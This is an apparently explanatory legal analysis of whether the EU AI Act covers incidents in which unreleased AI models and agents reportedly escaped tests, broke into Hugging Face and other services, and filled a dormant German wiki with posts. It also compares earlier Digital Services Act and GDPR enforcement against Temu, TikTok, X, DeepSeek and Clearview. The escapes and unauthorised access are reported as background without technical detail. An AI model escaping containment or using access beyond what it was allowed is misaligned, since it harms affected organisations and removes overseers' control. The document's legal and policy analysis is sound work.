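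The Act's wording supports him. A provider places a model on the market by supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and a provider isn't supplying a model when the model breaks out of a test. Under Recital 97, the duties for general-purpose models should apply once the models are on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around such concepts, and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

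### The Commission's three arguments

An unnamed Commission official replied to the lawyers' objection in the same Euronews report. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why a regulator would want to act, but the Act has no general rule that an effect in the EU is enough for it to apply. The closest provision is the output test in Article 2(1)(c), which covers AI systems and applies only if somebody in the EU uses what the system produces. Hugging Face's European customers were affected by the attack, but they did not use the output of OpenAI's agents.

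The Commission had made a different argument in early September, when it told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing the model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Later that month it told Soares that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks applies throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

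These arguments would cover different cases. The first requires an impact on the EU market. The argument from internal use requires a use that amounts to market placement, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. If the duties apply throughout the model's life, the Commission could in principle act against a careless test whose effects never left the laboratory, which is hard to reconcile with the official's promise not to enforce in the testing phase. The Commission may be waiting to read the companies' answers before it commits to an argument, but developers have little guidance on the rules for their next test.

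### Four routes for models used inside a company

The internal-use argument predates the incidents. Pistillo examines it in detail in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), written for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour. Internal deployment means that a developer makes a model available to its own staff, for example to write code or do research. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Pistillo writes about this deliberate use and does not discuss escapes.

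He finds four possible routes into the Act:

1. **Putting a system into service.** The definition includes supplying a system for the provider's "own use in the Union". An American developer that gives an internal system to staff in an EU office could meet it.
2. **Placing a system on the market.** This requires a commercial activity, which could include use in the provider's own business. Pistillo doubts this route because it stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and removes most of the difference from putting into service.
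3. **Using a system in the EU.** The Act also applies to deployers, the organisations or people that use an AI system under their own authority, if they are located in the EU. A developer's European staff could qualify.
4. **Using a system's output in the EU.** If a system in California produces research results and colleagues in Europe work with them, the output test could apply.

All four routes concern AI systems, while the Article 55 safety duties concern models. Pistillo connects the two through Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Developers seldom use a bare model internally. They give it tools, computing resources and permissions, which turn it into a system, so on this reading most internal use in the EU would bring the model under the Act.

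The best reply is in the same recital, which says that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this exemption only in a footnote, although it could cover a good deal of ordinary office work. It would be less help to a developer whose internal agents write the code for its commercial products, because that work is arguably essential to those products.

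### The exceptions Pistillo considers

One objection is that Article 2(1)(a) covers general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market and does not mention putting them into service. Pistillo answers with the link in Recital 97. He also argues that, under this reading, the Act would oddly cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

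Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer builds and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this exception narrowly, since Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. To distinguish the two, he borrows the criteria of scale and purpose from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. A small model that researchers deliberately train with a flaw to study that flaw would count as scientific research. Work on a better training process for the next commercial model would be product-oriented.

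He admits that scale is an uncertain guide, because some pure science, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is enormous. Purpose is uncertain too, since a general discovery may end up in a product. The research exception is unlikely to help much with the summer's incidents, because a model that the company also intends to sell does not have research as its sole purpose, even if a cybersecurity test of it may be scientific.

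Pistillo thinks the exclusion in Article 2(8) covers only the period before any deployment, internal or external. On his reading, the exclusion ends once staff use a system for everyday work in the EU, even if the public cannot use it. He leaves open which earlier activities it covers, such as whether it includes all training after the first large run.

### Which route fits each incident

| Incident | Was the model already released? | What could bring it under the Act |
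|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No | Earlier internal use in the EU, if there was any |
| OpenAI and the German-language wiki | Unclear | Internal use in the EU, if the agents were doing ordinary work there |
| OpenAI and RubyGems | Unclear | Release or internal use in the EU before the test |
| Anthropic, two named models | Possibly, depending on the date of the tests | Release in the EU before the test |
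| Anthropic, internal test model | No | Earlier internal use in the EU, if there was any |
| Meta | Unclear | Release or internal use in the EU before the test |

If OpenAI had used the models only for testing, none of Pistillo's routes fits the attack on Hugging Face, and Scannell's reading is better. But if OpenAI's European staff were already using the same models for their work, the models would arguably have been on the market in the Act's sense before the test began, so Article 2(8) would not have excluded the test. The AI Office could find this out by asking OpenAI who had access to the models, where, and from what date.

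Anthropic may be in a weaker position. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal test model. Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the models were on the EU market. Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic found the three cases by reviewing 141,006 past test runs, and some of those runs may predate a release. But Article 2(8) excludes only testing before release, so the exclusion does not apply to Opus 4.7 if customers in the EU could already use it when the test took place. The same is true of Mythos 5, even if only a few customers had access.

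The wiki incident may not have been a test. OpenAI described it as misalignment, meaning that the agents behaved in ways it did not intend. If they were doing ordinary internal work, the routes for internal deployment fit this incident better than the Hugging Face one, provided there was some use in the EU. The agents' posts were output and appeared on a German-language site, but they probably don't establish use in the EU, because the site was dormant and there is no sign that anybody in Europe used the posts.

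OpenAI's incident report is not an admission that the Act applies, because OpenAI signed the Code of Practice and could have reported the incident to honour its commitments under the Code. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the Code's deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki filled by agents does not clearly fit either category.

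The Commission would have to rely on the Act alone for Meta, because the company did not sign the Code. The argument from effects would also require an impact in the EU. That is probably easier to show for OpenAI. Faisal reports that the company said on 1 October it had warned over 100 organisations about possible access by its agents. In November, the Commission asked where the incidents had affected the EU, which would help it count the European ones.

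### What duties for released models allow the Commission to ask

The Commission can request information under Article 91 without first settling any of this. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell advanced models in the EU. Those models very likely have systemic risk, in which case the Article 55 duties already apply to both companies.

An escape by an unreleased model is relevant to those duties because a company may use the same staff, test environments and servers for released and unreleased models. If its safety assessment for a released model depends on test environments being secure, and another model has just escaped from one, the AI Office has good reason to ask whether the assessment still holds. Adversarial testing is also one of those duties, so the Office has an interest in how a provider carries out such tests.

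Article 55 goes somewhat further by requiring providers to assess risks that may stem from the "development" of models with systemic risk, as well as from their release and use. The Code also commits its signatories to assess risks before release, and to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable. Pistillo separates these duties from internal deployment. They concern how early a provider must start meeting its obligations for a model that the Act covers, and they do not by themselves bring a model under the Act.

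The Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later development from one large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The Commission could therefore treat OpenAI's unreleased models as the same model as one already on sale in Europe if they were new versions of it, but not if they came from a new pre-training run.

A developer could answer that the duty to assess development risks arises only if the model is released. A company that puts a model on sale would then have to show that it managed the risks while building it, but a company that abandons the model would not. This reading fits Recital 97 well, but it fits less well with the duty to notify the Commission that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, which can arise months before launch. Lawmakers evidently wanted the Commission to know about some models before they went on sale.

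The companies would therefore have had a poor case for refusing to answer an information request. They could have objected to a question that concerned only an unreleased model, but most questions about containment, monitoring and security apply to all their models. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at AIAL, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether companies were keeping their commitments under the Code, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident. In November the Commission asked how OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their practices, which is much the same check.

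A fine is harder to justify, because the Commission would have to identify a duty that the company had breached. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's unnamed sources said in December that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. A case based on that theory would invite a challenge in the Court of Justice, and the Commission could well lose if the model had never been released or used in the EU. It would have a stronger case if it argued that a company's risk assessment for its released models was inadequate and used the escape as evidence.

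A case about late reporting would be narrower still, because Article 55's duty to report "without undue delay" covers only serious incidents, which the Act defines by harms such as injury, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki incident weeks before the company said anything publicly, according to The Next Web, but thousands of unwanted posts on an abandoned website may not qualify as a serious incident. The Commission would have a better chance with a break-in that caused serious damage, if it could also show that the Act covered the model.

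### Calls to change the law

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain as soon as possible how it interprets the exclusion. He told MLex that judging each incident separately was "not enough for legal certainty". If the exclusion did cover models that escape, he said, "the AI Act would need to be updated". He also thinks companies may have to reduce some risks before a formal launch, because the danger begins when the technology exists.

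Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told Soares that the Commission already has the legal powers and should give the AI Office the political backing, money and expertise to use them. He also wants clearer rules against irresponsible conduct, backed by fines large enough to deter it, but does not want to ban research. Two other MEPs, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined an open letter asking EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk's summary, the letter also calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about their own models.

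In September a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Scannell disagrees, and told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and can only impose fines. He is wrong about restrictions, since the Commission can request one under Article 93 and fine a provider that does not comply.

His criticism is more convincing for unreleased models, because there is nothing on the market to withdraw. Pandit notes that even with a released model, a provider can say it has shut the model down and moved to another. He suggests that regulators clarify which safety measures they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until a company has fixed the problem. Such limits would do more than a recall to prevent another escape, but the Commission would first need a firm legal basis for applying them to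 tests.

California's SB 53, which Pistillo cites for comparison, expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their frontier models. Amending Article 55 to include a similar requirement, with a matching change to Article 2(8), would remove most of the doubt about internal use. Lawmakers would still have to deal separately with a model that escapes before it has been used for anything but testing.

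## How foreign companies answered earlier European requests

The AI Act requests are too recent to show how far foreign companies will cooperate, but European regulators have questioned foreign technology companies for years. The closest precedent is the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act against online platforms. National data protection authorities have dealt with a harder group, companies with no office in Europe.

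### Why the 2024 recipients were public

On 18 January 2024 the Commission sent information requests to 17 very large platforms and search engines and named all of them. These 17 services belonged to 11 companies, though Reuters' *EU sends information request to 17 tech firms including Amazon, Apple, Meta* calls the services themselves companies. Google owned five of the services. Two months later the Commission asked eight services about the risks of generative AI and again named each one, according to IAPP's *European Commission requests information from multiple VLOPs, VLOSEs under DSA* (2024).

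The Digital Services Act does not require the European Commission to say who has received a request, but anyone could have guessed most of the January 2024 recipients. The law's strictest rules apply only to services on the Commission's public list. The first list, published in the Commission's press release *Digital Services Act* (2023), had 19 services with at least 45 million monthly users each. The January 2024 requests went to every service on it except Wikipedia and X.

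There is no such list for general-purpose AI models, because the rules apply to their providers without a Commission decision. Article 52 of the AI Act does require a published list of models with systemic risk, but that list would only help identify companies that could have received the safety questions. The Commission therefore withheld much more information by not naming the companies in 2026 than it would have in 2024.

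Outsiders can also follow what happened to the 2024 recipients on a European Commission page that gives the date of each request, proceeding and fine for every designated service. By 6 November 2026, the Commission had opened proceedings against six of the 17 (AliExpress, Booking.com, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok) and had fined only AliExpress. The other 11 had at most received more requests. Some of the six cases had little to do with the January questions, which were about researchers' access to data. Most of the companies that received an AI Act request in August will probably also face no formal case in the next few years.

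### How long it took to get from a request to a fine

The table covers three services with Chinese owners or founders, and X as an American comparison. The dates come from the Commission's page, and the figures in brackets are the approximate number of months since the previous step.

| Service | First request | Proceedings opened | First preliminary findings | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AliExpress | 6 November 2023 | 14 March 2024 (4) | 18 June 2025 (15) | 20 July 2026 (13), €550 million |
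| Temu | 28 June 2024 | 31 October 2024 (4) | 28 July 2025 (9) | 28 May 2026 (10), €200 million |
| TikTok | 19 October 2023 | 19 February 2024 (4) | 15 May 2025 (15) | None |
| X | 12 October 2023 | 18 December 2023 (2) | 12 July 2024 (7) | 5 December 2025 (17), €120 million |

The three fines came 23 to 32 months after the first request. If the AI Office kept the same pace from 24 August 2026, it would open its first proceedings between late October and late December 2026 and impose its first fine between July 2028 and April 2029. The proceedings that Bloomberg's sources expect against OpenAI and Anthropic would come two to three months after the requests the companies reportedly received in October, about as fast as in the platform cases.

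Three fines are a small sample, and the AI Office could be quicker in a simple case. The Commission needed test purchases and expert analysis to show that a marketplace had misjudged its risks. Showing that a provider has not published a training-content summary mainly requires establishing when the model came onto the EU market and looking for the document. But as Christoph points out, the Commission's platform team was larger and had years of experience with competition cases.

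### What the four companies did

Temu answered the European Commission's information requests of June and October 2024, and the Commission used the replies as evidence against it, according to its *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). The other evidence included Temu's risk assessments, customs data and a mystery-shopping exercise in which a very high percentage of the chargers bought failed basic safety tests. Temu's main fault was assessing the risks of online shopping in general rather than those of its own site. An AI developer that sends the AI Office a similarly generic safety assessment could have the same problem.

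After the fine, the Commission accepted Temu's plan to correct its risk assessment on 26 October 2026. The plan has five measures and a four-month deadline for an interim assessment (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026). Three weeks later the Commission issued new preliminary findings that Temu's product checks, content moderation and penalties for sellers did not work (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). On 26 November, Euronews reported that, according to the Commission, Temu had also agreed to change commercial practices in the EU (*Temu agrees to change commercial practices in EU, says Commission*, 2026).

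Temu may have been less forthcoming in a separate investigation into foreign subsidies. In December 2025 Commission officials made an unannounced inspection in Ireland, which they could do only because Temu has premises there. In July 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that Temu had not complied with several requests for information and documents about its EU management, IT systems and business records, as Patašiūtė and Prakapavičius (2026) report for the law firm Sorainen. The Commission has not reached a final decision.

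AliExpress tried to settle by offering binding commitments on matters such as advertising transparency and the tracing of sellers. The Commission accepted them in June 2025, but on the same day it issued preliminary findings on illegal goods, and it fined the company 13 months later. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, reports that the Commission found the commitments lacked measurable targets and outside verification. Commitments that AI developers offer under the AI Act could be faulted for the same reasons.

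*AliExpress hit with record EU fine* (Oelofse, 2026) reports that AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it intended to appeal. The company had until 20 October to submit a plan, so the Commission's decision on it is due around 20 December. The Commission reduced the fine somewhat because enforcement of the law was still at an early stage, and it could well do the same with the first fines under the AI Act.

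TikTok is the best example of a request that led to a quick change. In April 2024 it launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, in France and Spain. On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to provide the risk assessment it should have made before the launch. TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission repeated the demand in a formal decision, opened proceedings and said it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to keep them out of the EU.

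A polite request had not been enough, and the threat to the product probably mattered more than a possible fine. The AI Office could make a similar threat against a model this early only if the case was urgent enough for interim measures.

TikTok has resisted much longer over its main app. More than three years after its first request, it has not been fined. But the Commission accepted commitments on its advertising archive in December 2025 and issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026, on addictive design, minors' accounts and the recommendation of harmful content. TikTok called the first set "categorically false", according to Business Recorder's *TikTok hit with charges of breaching EU online content rules* (2026).

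As in the Temu case, the Commission did not rely on TikTok's answers alone. For the latest findings, on 6 November, officials obtained the company's internal documents and analysed around 20,000 videos themselves. One official said they had not needed the exact algorithm (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

The American company X fared much like the Chinese-linked ones. The Commission fined it for failings that included paid blue checkmarks that deceived users and an advertising archive that outsiders could not properly examine (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026). X sued, but by March 2026 it had also paid. Its only other option was to provide a financial guarantee, according to TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026).

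In July the Commission accepted X's plan for the archive and for researchers' access to data, and gave the company six months to carry it out. It did so even though the board of national regulators had found the plan inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026).

The Commission addressed its decision to X.AI Holdings in Nevada as well as to X's Irish company. X.AI Holdings has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision or at least to remove the company as an addressee (EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026)). The case could matter to AI developers because a ruling could clarify when the Commission may fine a parent company outside the EU for what its service does inside the EU.

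None of the three fines was for failing to answer a request. All four companies answered enough for the Commission to build a case, and when TikTok was late, a formal decision followed within days. These cases are little guide to what happens when a company refuses to answer.

### DeepSeek's answer to Italy

DeepSeek came much closer to refusing a request from the Garante, the Italian data protection authority. On 28 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model, the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind its chatbot what personal data they collected, why, where they stored it and whether they had trained the model on it. It gave them 20 days to reply (Armangau, in *Italian data privacy agency probes China's DeepSeek AI*).

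The companies replied almost at once. According to the Garante, they said they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient. On 30 January it ordered them to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy, and opened an investigation.

DeepSeek's legal position was weak because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers companies outside the EU that offer services, even free ones, to people there, and many Italians had downloaded the app. The same position would be equally weak if a Chinese developer with European customers took it with the AI Office.

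The block was incomplete. The app had disappeared from the Italian Apple and Google stores a day before the order, but people who had already installed it could keep using it at first, and the website still worked. By early 2026 the Garante had not announced a fine or an end to the order.

Other authorities followed with different methods:

- **Berlin.** In May 2025 the city's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to stop sending German users' data to China or withdraw its app. It did neither. In June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, which obliged them to review it but not to remove it.
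- **Italy's competition authority.** This body, which also protects consumers, opened a case in June 2025 because DeepSeek did not clearly warn users that its answers could be false. It closed the case in January 2026 after the same two Chinese companies made binding commitments to improve the warnings.
- **The AI Office.** It was closely monitoring DeepSeek over concerns that included government surveillance and military uses, according to an internal document described in MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*.

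The consumer case is the most encouraging for the AI Office. Within a year, companies that had told one Italian regulator that European law did not apply to them were offering commitments to another. They may have taken better legal advice, or wanted to keep their access to the Italian market. The commitments also required little work, since a clearer warning is easy to add, while keeping Europeans' data out of China would have meant rebuilding the service. On this evidence, a Chinese developer is more likely to publish a training-content summary than to hand over its security procedures.

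### Clearview AI and the fines it has not paid

Armangau quotes Theodore Christakis, a professor of data law at the University of Grenoble, who asked how Europe could enforce a decision against a company with no legal representative there. "Even if they fine them, are they going to pay?" he said.

The case of Clearview AI, an American company, suggests that foreign companies do not always comply. Clearview collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells a search tool to police forces. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied with the French order, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. These penalties total €95.7 million.

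Clearview says that it has no place of business or customers in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it. The French authority found that the company had failed to cooperate because it answered only part of a questionnaire and did not reply to a formal notice. The privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview in Austria in October 2025, saying the company had ignored the EU decisions. The Dutch authority has considered holding Clearview's directors personally liable.

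European authorities can seize money only where they have jurisdiction, and American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines. A Commission fine is directly enforceable in every member state, but that is of little use if the company has no bank account or customers in any of them.

### Which of these companies the AI developers resemble

| Company | Office in the EU | Revenue from the EU | What regulators could block | Result |
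|---|---|---|---|---|
| AliExpress | Netherlands | Large | Website, app, parcels | Made commitments, fined, plans to appeal |
| Temu | Ireland | Large | Website, app, parcels | Answered, fined, changing its practices |
| TikTok | Ireland | Large | App and website | Withdrew one product, contests other findings |
| X | Ireland | Substantial | App and website | Paid the fine and sued |
| DeepSeek | None | Probably small | App and website, but not its downloadable models | Rejected one authority, later settled with another |
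| Clearview AI | None | None, by its own account | Almost nothing | Ignored the fines |

An office in Europe, revenue there and a product that can be blocked tend to go together, so six cases cannot show which matters most. DeepSeek had no European office and still made commitments in Italy, which suggests that an office is not essential. Clearview differed from the others because it had nothing to lose in Europe.

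OpenAI is clearly in the first group. It has an Irish company and many paying customers, and the Commission's page lists 159.1 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT as a search engine. The Commission would probably also publish any Digital Services Act requests it sent to OpenAI. Anthropic, too, has an Irish subsidiary and European business customers. Both companies have replied to the AI Office, which is consistent with the platform cases.

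The unnamed Chinese recipients could be in either group. Alibaba and ByteDance, which may be among them, have European subsidiaries, revenue from AliExpress and TikTok, and years of experience with the Commission. A small laboratory that publishes its weights and earns most of its money in China would be more like DeepSeek, and might not have an authorised representative.

The AI Office's financial penalties are also weaker. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of turnover, twice the limit for AI model providers. It also allows daily penalties until a company answers a formal decision, and Article 101 of the AI Act does not. The maximum fine can be difficult to calculate when a private company does not publish its turnover, which Martin says is true of ByteDance.

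The comparison with platforms is least useful for models with downloadable weights. TikTok could suspend the TikTok Lite rewards for every user in the EU, but a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Italy's order did not affect the copies of R1 on other people's computers, and within days of R1's release Microsoft and Amazon were offering the model through their own cloud services. Europeans could therefore keep using it without sending DeepSeek any data or money.

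The AI Office could ask a provider to withdraw such a model, and press repositories and cloud companies to stop offering it in the EU. That would make the model harder to find and deter businesses from using it. Existing copies would remain available, including modified versions without the developer's name. The threat of withdrawal, which probably influenced TikTok, is therefore much weaker against a developer that earns nothing from European users.

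When a model's weights are open, the AI Office can download the model and test it without the developer's cooperation, much as the Commission tested chargers it bought on Temu. Tests can reveal dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards, but they cannot reliably show what data the developer trained on, whether it respected copyright opt-outs or how it protects its unreleased models. The Office still depends on the developer's reply for that information.
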